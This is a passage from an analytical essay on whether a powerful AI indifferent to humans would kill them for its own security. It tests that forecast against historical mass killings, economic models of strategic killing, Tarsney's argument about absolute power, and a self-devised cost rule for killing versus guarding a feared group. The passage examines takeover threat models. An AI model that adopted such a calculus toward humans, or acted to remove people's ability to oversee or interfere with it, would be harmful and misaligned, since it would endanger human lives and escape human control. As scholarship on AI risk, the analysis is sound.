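The disagreement is therefore about the left-hand column. Someone who puts the chance at 80% believes that nearly everyone with the power to exterminate has also faced strong restraints. Someone who puts it at 20% believes that many rulers had little to lose and few scruples, and would have exterminated their enemies if security had given them much reason to. She therefore takes the rarity of extermination as strong evidence that security did not give them much reason.

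Shaw's objection to Chirot and McCauley also applies here. If many wars gave nobody a reason to treat civilians as enemies, those wars would have passed without extermination under either explanation. Counting them makes extermination look rarer but doesn't help to choose between the explanations. It would be much more informative to look only at rulers who feared a group and had little to hold them back, and a few such cases could be better evidence than centuries of ordinary warfare. Among these rulers, a strong security reason should lead to extermination fairly often. If there were only a 10% chance that extermination would be rare among them given a strong reason, finding that it was rare would lower belief in the strong reason from 50% to about 10%.

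The 46% measures belief in a strong security reason among humans, not the probability that an AI would kill anyone. An indifferent AI with a similar reason would not be held back by pity, but it might still decide against killing because of the waste and trouble involved.

### Near-absolute power

Human rulers may also be a poor guide because they had so little power. Tarsney compares two kinds of power to prove that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power when we don't know its goals. With four possible outcomes, for example, an agent with the first kind can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent with the second kind can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

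An agent that is easy to please, and values three of the outcomes at 1 and the last at 0, does better in the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, does better in the position that lets it make its favourite more likely, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. We would have to know which kind of agent it is to predict which position it will seek. Many real choices have this form, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up some of another.

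This difficulty disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both of the agents above would want it, and no agent that maximizes expected utility could do better in any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. A good chance of getting it would therefore tempt most such agents, and they might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it, unless they already had excellent prospects without it or the sacrifices were very great.

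Few if any humans have had that chance. Tarsney observes that in a world like the present one, even the most powerful individuals can't aspire to anything like absolute power, and seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. The convergence thesis may therefore predict relatively little about what anyone in such a world will do. If so, the moderation of human rulers is not much evidence against the thesis, because it did not clearly predict anything else. It would predict a good deal more about a machine that could realistically take control of everything.

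The argument also partly supports the skeptic. If future AI systems operate among many rivals of similar strength, as human rulers do, they too will lack a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and the human record becomes a better guide to their behaviour. Also, Tarsney's result is about seeking power, which need not mean taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings he asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power does tend to reduce another's. Even then, an agent could remove humans' ability to interfere without killing them.

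### What defenders have to concede

If restraints explain why powerful people seldom exterminated those they feared, then a convergent reason to kill is not enough to predict killing, even by an agent that is powerful and afraid. Those who use this reply must therefore also argue that the AI would be indifferent to human lives, or very nearly so, and that killing would have fewer drawbacks for it than other ways of being safe. Both claims about future machines need their own evidence, as Soares accepts in the case of indifference.

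The two additions are harder to combine than they first appear. Defenders usually say that killing people would take little effort because the AI would be so powerful. But Christiano argued that a powerful AI would also need very few of its resources to spare people, so the more powerful defenders assume the AI is, the more indifferent it has to be for their argument to work. A weaker AI might face more risk from the people it spared, but it would also face more risk in a fight. Defenders can avoid this difficulty by supposing that the AI is weak enough to need safety from humans and strong enough to kill them without much risk. There may well be such a period, but nobody knows how long it would last.

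A skeptic may also complain that the reply makes the forecast impossible to test, because its defenders can explain any historical case. When a ruler exterminates a group he fears, they can point to his security reason, and when he doesn't, they can point to his restraints. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, writing that one would expect a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence for the claim in its title, but it isn't.

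This is a fair objection to relying on the bare fact that extermination is rare, but it applies to the skeptic as well. Both explanations imply that extermination should be rare, so its rarity does little to support either one. They differ over what happens when the restraints are weak. If the security reason is strong, powerful people who fear a group should kill much more often when the group is useless to them, cannot retaliate, and has no outsiders to protect it, whereas if the security reason is weak, removing those restraints should make much less difference.

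The knights Stacey describes seem to fit the defenders' argument, but they are a poor test of it. Christian knights usually took other Christian knights prisoner, but commonly gave no quarter in their wars against Muslims, to whom they did not extend the same code. They also believed they were fighting for God, so doctrine could explain the killing even if security was not a motive. A better test would be a case with weak restraints and little hatred or doctrine, but such cases are harder to find.

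The reply also needs a measure of restraint that does not depend on the outcome. If a historian concludes that a ruler must have been weakly restrained because he killed so many people, the theory can again explain any outcome. *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) argues that research on genocide has lacked a strong theory of why some conflicts escalate to mass violence while others with a similar probability of escalating do not. It proposes also studying the conflicts that did not escalate and what restrained them. Such research could undermine the reply, because it might show that rulers who pulled back faced no more restraint than rulers who went ahead. The reply would then no longer explain why extermination is rare.

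## How rare calculated mass killing is

Skeptics and defenders of the forecast mostly agree that powerful people have seldom exterminated the groups they feared, but they disagree about why. Some political scientists who study mass killing would dispute that premise, because they think leaders often choose mass killing deliberately to deal with a threat. If so, history might support the forecast instead of undermining it. But mass killing need not be extermination, and a leader can choose a policy deliberately and still hate its victims, so the skeptics' premise could still be true even if these scholars are right.

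### Rare out of what?

How rare mass killing looks depends on how many deaths are required and what counts as an opportunity. The Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2022-23* (2022), from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, reports that one or two countries a year see a new mass killing, meaning that an armed force deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that the project's December 2025 forecast covered 168 countries, so the rate is about 1% per country per year. India had the highest risk of any country not already suffering large-scale violence, but the project gave even India only a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026.

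Most countries in most years, however, contain no group that anyone with an army badly wants to remove. In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) look only at uprisings that aimed to overthrow a national leader, secede, win independence from a colonial power or expel a foreign army. They count a mass killing when forces under the government's direction intentionally kill 1,000 or more noncombatants in one sustained event.

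Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, examined which of the internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 led to genocide or to *politicide*, in which the killers choose victims mainly for their political opposition. Under her definition, both require a sustained policy intended to destroy a group in whole or in part, but there is no minimum number of deaths. The definition therefore covers the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran, but not the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, which was over too quickly.

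| Count | Minimum deaths | Out of | Share with mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning Project | 1,000 in a year | All countries in a given year | About 1% |
| Harff | None | 126 internal wars and regime collapses, 1955–97 | 28% |
| Perkoski and Chenoweth | 1,000 | 308 uprisings, 1955–2013 | 43% |
| Perkoski and Chenoweth | 1,000 | The 173 nonviolent uprisings among these | 23% |
| Perkoski and Chenoweth | 1,000 | The 135 violent uprisings among these | 68% |

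The objection is about people who had both the power to kill a group and a security reason to do it. Of the denominators in the table, uprisings come closest to that, because a government facing one usually has the stronger army and always has something to fear. Mass killing is not rare in uprisings, and Perkoski and Chenoweth compare the odds to a coin flip.

The figure is lower for wars in general. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard 2022) cites an estimate that states have targeted civilians in between a fifth and a third of all wars. But many wars offer little opportunity for mass killing. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016) reports that about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during wars within a state. That fits Shaw's complaint about wars between states, and a skeptic who counts every such war as a massacre that somebody decided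 against is overcounting the opportunities.

The count also depends on the minimum death toll. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) identifies only 43 atrocities since 1945 with at least 50,000 civilian deaths. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) identifies 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, because it requires only 25 deaths a year. Its definition is stricter about intent, however, and requires evidence that the killers meant to destroy a group or make it fear for its survival.

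None of these figures is a rate of extermination, and most of them include massacres meant only to frighten the survivors. The figures also don't separate calculated killing from killing driven by hatred. A skeptic can also point out that about a third of the governments facing armed rebellion killed fewer than 1,000 civilians.

### A policy chosen by a few

Benjamin Valentino praised Chirot and McCauley for showing how rare genocide is, but he also made one of the most influential arguments that mass killing is calculated. The two views are compatible, since people can calculate and usually decide against killing. *Final solutions* (Valentino, 2001), his doctoral dissertation, examines killings in the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Armenia, Nazi Germany, Rwanda, Guatemala and Afghanistan. He argues that the impetus usually comes from a small group of political or military leaders rather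 than from ordinary people, and that these leaders often go ahead without the active support of the wider society. In his account, they turn to killing to counter their most dangerous threats and solve their most difficult problems.

This counts against the view that mass killing comes from the hatreds of a whole society. It doesn't show that the leaders were free of hatred, since a dozen fanatics in control of an army would fit the same description.

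Better evidence for calculation comes from guerrilla wars. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) covers 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, and defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Guerrillas are hard to find and defeat directly, but they often depend on local civilians for supplies, so a government can hurt them by attacking those civilians. The study found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the local population actively supported the guerrillas, or when the guerrillas posed a major military threat to the regime.

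We would expect this pattern if governments were using murder to solve a military problem. The threat was also real in many of these wars, unlike the threats governments have invented about harmless minorities. Hatred could explain some of the pattern, because soldiers may well hate villagers who feed the people shooting at them. But a government that acted only on old hatreds would have little reason to kill more when its enemy relied on villagers for supplies.

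Mass killing is less common in nonviolent uprisings than in violent ones, but this gap is harder to interpret than the earlier evidence. Nonviolent movements have often brought down brutal regimes, so they threaten a ruler's power, though usually not his life. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that rulers who fear for their lives will hold on at any cost and turn to mass killing as a last resort. They also suggest that soldiers ordered to shoot unarmed people may refuse or change sides. If rulers spare peaceful crowds because they can't rely on their troops, the lower rate is weak evidence of how much they wanted to kill.

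Massacres may also cause insurgency, since people who have watched the army kill their neighbours have a reason to take up arms. Leader Maynard cites Guatemala in the 1970s, where the military regime responded to a left-wing insurgency by massacring Maya communities. Many Maya then joined the guerrillas, which strengthened the insurgency the regime was trying to defeat.

### Rational means and irrational ends

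Valentino also argues that the leaders responsible for the Armenian genocide, the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide turned to killing as a last resort, after emigration and deportation had failed to remove the groups they targeted. If he is right, these leaders wanted the groups gone more than they wanted them dead, and some might have settled for an easier means of removing them.

In *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's later book of the same name, Stanton disputes Valentino's account of the history. He writes that the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert to kill them, and that Hutu extremists let no Tutsi escape from Rwanda in 1994. If the extremists had only wanted the Tutsi out of the country, they would have let them leave.

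That is a good argument that Rwanda's killers would not have accepted an expulsion, but a weaker argument that they had no security motive. Violence around independence had driven more than 300,000 Tutsi into exile, and the army that invaded Rwanda in 1990 recruited mostly from Tutsi exiles. A leader who remembered this could have closed the roads purely as a calculation, to keep Tutsi from leaving and later returning armed.

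Stanton's main objection is that, even if the leaders did try deportation first, Valentino has not explained why they wanted to be rid of these people at all. Jews threatened Germany only in Hitler's fantasies. The death camps were a carefully planned means to the goal of a Europe without Jews, but Stanton considers that goal utterly irrational. He thinks such goals mostly arise from nationalism, ethnic hatred, religious intolerance and racism, which Valentino treats as secondary to political and military conflict.

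Stanton also complains that Valentino skewed his sample by choosing five politicides and only three genocides. Harff's list suggests that this mix was fairly representative. She labels 25 of its 37 episodes, some of which she merges for her statistics, as politicide alone. That is about two in three, close to Valentino's five in eight. But her labels support Stanton on Guatemala. He says Valentino ignores the ethnic side of a war in which soldiers slaughtered whole Mayan villages, and Harff classifies that case as both politicide and genocide.

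If most leaders who killed for security badly misjudged the danger, their record is evidence more about how frightened and prejudiced people act than about what an agent that judged the danger correctly would do. Such an agent would have found no security reason to kill Europe's Jews. It might have found one to attack villages that really were feeding a guerrilla army, although the Guatemalan regime's experience suggests that it should have carefully considered the alternatives.

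### A regime that ruined itself

If leaders use mass killing as a strategy for staying in power, it should at least have looked promising when they chose it. Kaufman (2006), in *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice*, tested this on the Rwandan genocide. The leaders were the Akazu, a faction of Hutu extremists around the president's wife, and their enemy was the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), the army of mostly Tutsi exiles. In February 1993 the RPF had advanced to within 23 kilometres of the capital before international pressure made it withdraw, and the Rwandan army was falling apart. A peace agreement promised to hand power to a coalition of the RPF and moderate Hutu.

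According to Kaufman, the Akazu could either give up power peacefully and try to influence the new government, or fight a war they were going to lose. They chose to fight, but sent their most reliable units to organise the murder of unarmed civilians while weaker units faced the RPF. More than half a million Tutsi civilians died. The RPF predictably overran the country and drove out the regime.

Political scientists who see the genocide as rational argue that everyone who took part would stay loyal to the regime for fear of the RPF's revenge, and that the killing would destroy the RPF's base of support inside Rwanda. Kaufman accepts both points but thinks they fall well short of explaining the decision. If the Akazu wanted only power, an ordinary coup would have been enough. If they needed a war to rally support, a war without genocide might have brought them French military help. Two scholars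 have suggested that the killers planned to regroup in exile after the genocide, but Kaufman says there is no evidence of such a plan. He concludes that the perpetrators cared more about killing Tutsi than about staying in power.

Kaufman attributes the killing to what he calls symbolic politics rather than calculation. Hutu leaders had inherited a story in which the Tutsi were foreign invaders who had enslaved the Hutu and would do so again, and propaganda used this story to justify extermination. Fear is an essential part of his explanation. In October 1993 Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi murdered the country's Hutu president, and the violence that followed killed 50,000 people and sent 150,000 Hutu refugees into Rwanda. Kaufman quotes a young Rwandan who said that his neighbours heard over and over that the Tutsi were coming to kill them, and acted more from fear than from hate.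 Kaufman thinks the organisers came to believe their own propaganda that ordinary Tutsi were as dangerous as the RPF.

Kaufman's evidence counts strongly against the idea that the genocide was a sensible way to keep power, but much less against the idea that the killers thought they were removing a threat. Their belief about who threatened them came from the myths, which also greatly exaggerated the threat.

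Kaufman's other case is the Sudanese civil war, which President Nimeiri restarted in 1983 by breaking up the autonomous southern region and imposing Islamic law on it. Southern allies had helped save his government in 1976, but he abandoned them and brought his Islamist rivals into power, and those rivals soon replaced him. Kaufman argues that the hatred stopped short of genocide because northern myths justified dominating the south but not exterminating its people, and he notes that southern refugees found shelter in the northern capital. Harff, however, counts the same war as a politicide with two million victims, which makes it one of the deadliest episodes on her list.

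Kaufman grants that two cases can't settle the matter and that economic decline, which rationalists stress, helps explain why leaders in both countries acted when they did.

### Ordinary security thinking, radicalized

Leader Maynard tries to avoid choosing between calculation and fanaticism as explanations. He agrees with Valentino that mass killing is strategic, and with Valentino's critics that the strategy makes sense only to people with certain beliefs. He thinks the important beliefs are familiar ideas about security, war and public order that the killers have taken to an extreme, and that they need not include extraordinary hatred or a dream of remaking society.

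He calls the people who hold them "security hardliners". They portray civilians as threats and accuse them of serious crimes. They deny that the victims belong to the same community as everyone else, praise violence against them as tough and dutiful, and promise that it will bring great benefits. They also persuade themselves and others that there is no real alternative. Not every killer has to believe all of this. Some believe it half-heartedly, and others go along because the institutions they work for have adopted it. Organisations that carry out mass killings sometimes go to great lengths to keep out sadists and men consumed by hatred.

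The belief that there is no alternative is especially important because a leader who holds it will never look for an easier means. He may feel that he is acting on necessity alone, even though an observer with better information might see several other options.

Leader Maynard illustrates this with the Armenian genocide. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia during the First World War. This fear alone cannot explain the genocide, though it can make the killing look like a ruthless state's rational response to danger. The vast majority of Armenians did not collaborate with Russia, and the government could have protected itself against a rebellion by less extreme means. Other European empires had similar worries about minorities and did not annihilate them.

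This comparison somewhat supports the skeptic, because if several governments had much the same security reason to exterminate and only one did, the reason was probably not very strong in itself. A defender of the forecast could answer that the other empires faced stronger restraints, but Leader Maynard's point that milder measures were enough suggests that an unsentimental government might not have needed restraining.

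One of his four main case studies is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. Democracies did much of this bombing, which killed civilians on a huge scale. It is about as clear a case of mass killing used as a means to an end as there is in modern history. Many people in the Allied countries hated the enemy by then, but their governments had no plan to wipe out the Germans or the Japanese, and the bombing stopped when those countries surrendered.

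### When the definition decides the answer

Stanton and Leader Maynard describe the Holocaust very differently without obviously disagreeing about the facts. Stanton emphasises that its purpose was irrational, while Leader Maynard observes that even killing based on the fantasy of a Jewish world conspiracy was meant to protect the state and the community from imagined enemies. Hardly any cases count as instrumental if any trace of hatred disqualifies them, but even the Holocaust counts, as an act of security policy, if a sincere belief in a threat is enough.

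The share of Harff's 37 episodes that look like killing for security falls from 86% to 32% if we exclude those where ethnic or religious hatred may have played a part. She writes that the killers in a politicide typically attack an opposition's potential supporters to destroy its ability to challenge the regime, which is close to a security motive. Politicide plays some part in 32 of the episodes. If we drop the ones she also labels genocide, 25 are left. In 13 of those, the victims were also an ethnic or other communal group, such as the rural Kurds whom Iraq attacked in the late 1980s for supporting Kurdish parties. Dropping these as well leaves 12. Even these 12 are not clear cases of killing for security alone, because people can hate communists or landlords as much as they hate another ethnic group.

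Some definitions of genocide almost rule out purely instrumental cases, and do so even more directly. Harff quotes the sociologist Helen Fein, who defines genocide partly as killing that continues "regardless of the surrender or lack of threat offered by the victim." Someone who killed only to remove a threat would stop once the threat was gone, so by Fein's definition he would not have committed genocide. A skeptic therefore can't use her definition to show that purely instrumental genocides are rare, though it may be a good one for other purposes.

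Definitions can also make calculated killing look like hatred. Hoeffler points out that political violence often follows ethnic lines and many places are dominated by one ethnic group, so a massacre meant to cut off a rebel army may kill almost only members of one group. People may later call it genocide even if nobody set out to destroy the group. She also cites a survey of a community in north-western Rwanda, which had found only one Tutsi there before 1994. About 5% of the population died in the genocide. The dead included a number of Hutu, and many of the victims had been called troublemakers or owned more land than their neighbours. Some of the killers used the ethnic extermination as cover to settle scores or take land.

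A more useful test is whether the killers would still have killed if an easier measure had made them equally safe. Their hatred doesn't settle this, because a soldier who loathes the enemy may still stop shooting when they surrender, and an official with no strong feelings about a minority may go on killing because he thinks its surrender is a trick. The killings in guerrilla wars look largely instrumental by this test, since governments killed more where the guerrillas depended more on civilians. The Rwandan genocide looks largely non-instrumental, since its leaders gave up their best chance of safety to continue it. The Armenian case remains open, since nobody knows whether the Ottoman leaders would have settled for milder measures.

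### Killing everyone

The evidence for calculated killing is strongest in cases where the killers had the least reason to kill everyone. A government trying to cut off a guerrilla army's supplies needs villagers to stop helping the guerrillas or to leave. Butcher and colleagues think most perpetrators in their data wanted to expel a group, intimidate it into political irrelevance or rally their own side against it, and did not intend to kill all or even most of its members. They write that evidence of a group's total destruction is exceedingly rare, and that even the Nazis did not achieve it.

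In their study of 43 of the largest atrocities, Conley and Hazlett found that 37% ended because the killers had carried the violence to its intended conclusion. Almost none of the victim groups disappeared, so the killers must usually have intended something less than extermination, and they stopped although they could have gone on.

In another 26% of the cases, the killers were forced from power, so we don't know where they would have stopped. The Rwandan regime, for example, showed no sign of stopping before it lost the war. Extermination is defined by its aim, so failed attempts count too. Completed exterminations are therefore rarer than attempts, and the skeptic can use only the figure for attempts, which nobody has established.

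Nearly all of these counts begin after 1945, which is also a problem for the skeptic. Butcher and colleagues found references to the destruction of several indigenous peoples in Brazil and Russia, and they mention the Aboriginal people of Tasmania and the Yana of northern California as other possible cases. They infer that total destruction may have been more common in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to *Civilized Barbarism*, most studies of civilian harm in war leave out colonial wars. The exception it names is a study of guerrilla wars by Valentino and his colleagues, which includes colonial wars but does not examine what was distinctive about them.

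These gaps matter because the forecast is about an agent far stronger than its victims, and settlers and empires were often far stronger than the peoples they attacked. If extermination was more common in those attacks than in the wars that political scientists usually count, the usual figures understate how common it is when power is very unequal. But settlers often wanted land more than safety, so these cases are better evidence about killing for resources than about killing to remove a threat.

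The second line of the objection therefore holds in a narrower form than skeptics usually give it. Since 1945, at least, people with the power to destroy a whole group have seldom done so. But governments that feared a group have often deliberately killed thousands of its members, usually for a mix of reasons that included safety. Many stopped once the survivors had submitted or fled, presumably because that made the governments safe enough. An AI would have the same reason to stop only if it could be confident that the surviving humans would not build a rival.

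## When killing a feared group pays, and three historical tests

A ruler who has a feared group at his mercy can kill its members or keep them alive under guard. If he neither hates them nor cares about them, he will do whichever leaves him better off. The economic version of the skeptical case implies that killing will seldom be the better choice. Economists have worked out this calculation in most detail for rulers who want money, but rulers who want safety face some of the same costs.

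### Killing for a larger share of the revenue

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) asked in *Strategic Mass Killings* whether a decision to exterminate an opponent could come from rational calculation, whatever reasons the killers gave. Their model has a country with two groups, one of which holds power. The government gets income from taxes on what people produce and from natural resources such as oil, which takes few workers to extract.

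The group out of power first decides whether to rebel. If it does, both groups spend resources on fighting, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The group that ends up in power then divides the government's income and decides how many members of the other group to kill.

The winners must give the losers a share of the income because of the danger of another rebellion, a commitment to democracy or pressure from abroad. The size of this share depends on the losers' numbers. A fairness level *f*, between 0 and 1, measures how close the share comes to a proportional one. If the losers make up 40% of the population, they get 40% of the income when *f* is 1 and 20% when *f* is 0.5. The winners have an incentive to kill losers because a smaller group gets a smaller share, but they also lose the taxes the dead would have paid.

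Suppose the population is *N*, the ruling group has *R* members, each person produces *p* and pays a fraction *t* of it in tax, and natural resources bring in *E*. Once the rulers have killed *M* people, killing one more changes their income by about

*f* · *R* · *E* / (*N* − *M*)² − (1 − *f*) · *t* · *p*.

The first term is the extra resource money the rulers can keep. The second is the tax the victim would have paid, minus the part the rulers would have had to hand back to the losers. Without resource money, the first term is zero and killing never benefits the rulers. With it, the first term grows as *M* rises, so each death brings them more than the one before. They will therefore kill either nobody or as many people as they can, which means the whole rival group unless a foreign army would intervene first.

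Killing can pay only if *f* is larger than the share of the government's income that comes from taxes. Take an invented country of 100 people, with 60 in the ruling group and 40 in the other. Each person produces 10 units and pays 2 in tax, oil brings in another 200, and *f* is 0.8. Taxes then make up half of the government's income of 400. The rival group is entitled to 32% of that income, which leaves the rulers 272. If they killed all 40, the income would fall to 320, but they would keep all of it. Changing one figure at a time can reverse the result:

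| | Rulers' revenue if they spare the group | Rulers' revenue if they kill all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 272 | 320 |
| No oil | 136 | 120 |
| Everyone five times as productive | 816 | 800 |
| *f* of 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 368 | 320 |

The third row shows how paying taxes protects productive people. In the last row, rulers who are free to exploit a group have little to gain from killing it, so forcing a bad government to share more fairly may give it a reason to kill. Esteban and colleagues think this can happen when outsiders push a resource-rich dictatorship towards democracy. By contrast, a credible threat to send troops limits how many people the rulers can kill, and below a certain number killing is no longer worth it to them. Morelli (2016), in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, adds that judging either policy requires looking at the country's economy and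 social divisions.

The rulers in this model are indifferent to the other group, but they let it live whenever its taxes are worth more to them than its share of the oil. This supports Barnett's claim that peace can rest on costs alone. It also supports the reply in *AGI and war* that people lose this protection once most wealth comes from resources and hardly any from their work.

Security plays only a small part in the model. The winners have to share with the losers partly because the losers could rebel again, but the winners kill to enlarge their own share, not to prevent a rebellion. Esteban and colleagues say that a richer version should also account for a smaller group being less able to rebel.

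Their model also treats driving people out of the country as equivalent to killing them, since both reduce the number of claimants. The paper opens with Thomas Jefferson's threat to fight any hostile tribe until it was "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi", two outcomes the model doesn't distinguish. So the model can explain why rulers want fewer rivals, but not why they would kill rivals they could expel.

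### The evidence from oil

Esteban and colleagues illustrate their argument with Darfur, a region of western Sudan where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Deaths are estimated at 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people lost their homes. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, while its people still produced little. Peace agreements elsewhere in the country had led people to expect elections, and it was increasingly clear that foreign governments would be slow to intervene.

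One case chosen to fit a model is weak support for it, so they also compared countries between 1960 and 2007, using data collected under Barbara Harff's direction. The larger a country's oil production was relative to its economy, the more likely it was to have a mass killing. This held after they adjusted for civil war, ethnic polarization, trade, military rule and whether a mass killing was under way the year before. Earlier studies had found that rich countries and democracies were less likely to have mass killings, but most of that effect disappeared after the same adjustments.

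They then compared ethnic minorities between 1996 and 2000 by matching maps of each group's territory with maps of oil and gas fields. Groups with more of their territory over oil or gas were more likely to suffer massacres or forced resettlement. Economically disadvantaged groups, which the researchers take to be less productive, were also more likely to suffer massacres. Both results fit the model, because oil raises the gain from killing and low productivity reduces the loss. In the 2015 published version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner report that the evidence confirms the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

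The results do not establish the motive for the killings. The measure of massacres covers army killings of suspected rebel supporters, and oil gives people in a region a reason to rebel and the government a reason to want fewer people there. An army in an oil region might therefore kill for revenue, security or both. Oil states also differ from other states in many ways that statistical adjustments do not fully capture.

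Esteban and colleagues have a good explanation for why mass killing is more common in civil wars than in wars between states. By their count, about a third of civil wars between 1960 and 2000 involved mass killing (50 out of 152), but none of the 23 wars between states did. The inhabitants of a foreign country have no claim on the victor's budget, so the victor gains nothing by killing them. If a state destroys a foreign people anyway, as Athens and Rome did, it must have some other reason.

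### Killing and the peace that follows

A ruler who kills for security wants to prevent a later war. The political scientists Gary Uzonyi and Richard Hanania studied whether mass killing does that, using all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. According to their summary, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal*, peace lasted longer after wars in which the government had committed mass killing during the fighting, but fighting resumed sooner when the government began killing after the war had ended.

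Uzonyi and Hanania attribute the difference to how the killing affects the opposition. Mass killing during a war reduces the opposition's opportunities to take up arms again, while killing that begins afterwards gives people new grievances without making them less able to fight. On this account, a government that begins killing survivors after defeating its enemies would make itself less safe.

The result for killing during a war suggests that atrocities don't always backfire, but other explanations are possible. *Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, from Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), reports that peace lasts longer after military victories, especially victories by governments, than after other outcomes. A government that is winning outright may also be in the best position to massacre its opponents' supporters, so the victory, rather than the killing, might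 account for some of the long peace. Uzonyi and Hanania adjusted for the conditions under which governments are more likely to kill, but such adjustments usually reduce this kind of problem without removing it.

Governments also have more to fear than renewed civil war. The University of Kansas' *Study* (2016) describes work by Nazli Avdan and Uzonyi, who found that government mass killing made domestic terrorism worse between 1971 and 2011. Avdan attributes this to a desire for retribution that violent groups could exploit. A government might therefore kill enough people to prevent another war and still face more terrorism.

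Nigeria's government, like Guatemala's, made new enemies through violence. According to Cederman (2020), ethnic groups in the Niger Delta at first opposed foreign oil companies peacefully. The government responded with violence that targeted civilians by ethnicity, and an armed conflict began around 2004.

Uzonyi and Hanania argue that foreign troops who intervene to protect civilians should be prepared to stay for a long time. If they stop a massacre and go home, they may make another war more likely, because the government is no longer securing the peace by killing and nobody else is guarding it.

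### A rule for choosing between guarding and killing

The rule that follows is a simplification devised here for comparing cases, and comes from no published study. For an agent that looks only to its own interest, killing a feared group beats guarding it when

*c* + *v* < *m* + *qL*.

Here *c* is what the killer expends to kill the group, *v* is what the group is worth to the killer alive, *m* is what the killer expends to guard it, *q* is the chance that it revolts successfully despite the guard, and *L* is what the killer would lose if it did. The left side is the total loss from killing the group, and the right side is the total loss from guarding it, including the remaining risk of a successful revolt.

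Suppose a king has captured a walled port and is planning for the next twenty years. In that time the inhabitants would pay him 100 talents of silver in taxes, and a garrison would cost him 40. There is a 5% chance that they would throw out the garrison, which would cost him 400. Killing them would cost 30, mostly because other towns would then resist him for longer, and he would also lose the 100 in taxes. So killing costs 30 + 100 = 130 talents, and guarding costs 40 + 0.05 × 400 = 60. The king would therefore spare the port unless the chance of a successful revolt rose above 22.5%.

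Now suppose merchants find a better harbour and the port's expected taxes fall to 10 talents. Killing then costs 40 talents, less than the 60 for guarding. A king without scruples who had only those two options would kill the inhabitants, even though they had become no more dangerous.

But he has other options. He could pull down the walls, which might let him halve the garrison and cut the chance of a successful revolt to 1%. Guarding would then cost 20 + 0.01 × 400 = 24 talents. Or he could expel the inhabitants for 15 talents, lose the 10 in taxes and accept a 2% chance that they come back with an army, for a total of 33. Both are cheaper than killing. The rule compares killing with only one way of guarding, and a competent king would look for better options before he acted.

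Besides the soldiers' time, the cost *c* includes resistance by people who expect to die anyway, the hostility of outsiders, and the chance that the killing fails or makes new enemies. It can be negative if a massacre frightens other groups into obedience. Nobody can observe *q*, and a frightened ruler is likely to guess too high. *State-Committed Mass Atrocities in Civil Wars* (Uzonyi 2026) treats uncertainty as a key factor in the escalation of political violence. When *L* is very large, a small change in the guess can reverse the decision. If the king stood to lose 10,000 talents, each percentage point added to his estimate of *q* would add 100 talents to the expected cost of guarding.

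### Athens, Mytilene and Melos

The rule is easier to judge against real decisions, especially ones in which somebody argued openly for destroying a weaker enemy. Athens, Rome and the United States each faced such a choice. These three cases can disprove a claim that strong states always kill the weaker enemy, or never do, and they show which drawbacks people had in mind. They are less useful for explaining why leaders acted, since leaders do not always give their real reasons. They also can't show how often strong states destroy the people they fear, because they are famous partly for their recorded arguments and so leave out victims nobody wrote about and enemies nobody thought of killing.

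Mytilene, the chief city on the island of Lesbos, was an ally of Athens and had its own fleet. It revolted in 428 BC, while Athens was at war with Sparta, and surrendered the next year after a siege exhausted its food. Athens feared that other allies would follow its example. According to the historian Thucydides, who lived through the war, the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill all the men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day many Athenians regretted the vote, and the assembly debated it again.

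Cleon, the leading supporter of the order, argued that subject cities would revolt on the slightest pretext if failed revolts were punished so lightly. Diodotus replied that the assembly should consider only what was useful to Athens, since it was not a court. However guilty the Mytileneans were, he would not ask for their deaths unless killing them would benefit Athens.

Diodotus thought Athens would be worse off if it killed the Mytileneans. People who revolt expect to succeed, he said, so the death penalty does not deter them. If rebels would be killed even if they surrendered, the next city would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a longer siege and capture a ruined city that could pay no tribute. He also pointed out that the common people in the subject cities mostly favoured Athens. In Mytilene they had forced the surrender as soon as their leaders gave them weapons. If Athens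 killed them, the common people elsewhere would side with the rebels.

The Mytileneans were helpless and would have been easy to kill, but Diodotus expected *c* in the rule to be high because of how other cities would react. Cleon expected their reaction to favour Athens, which would make *c* negative, but neither man could prove his prediction.

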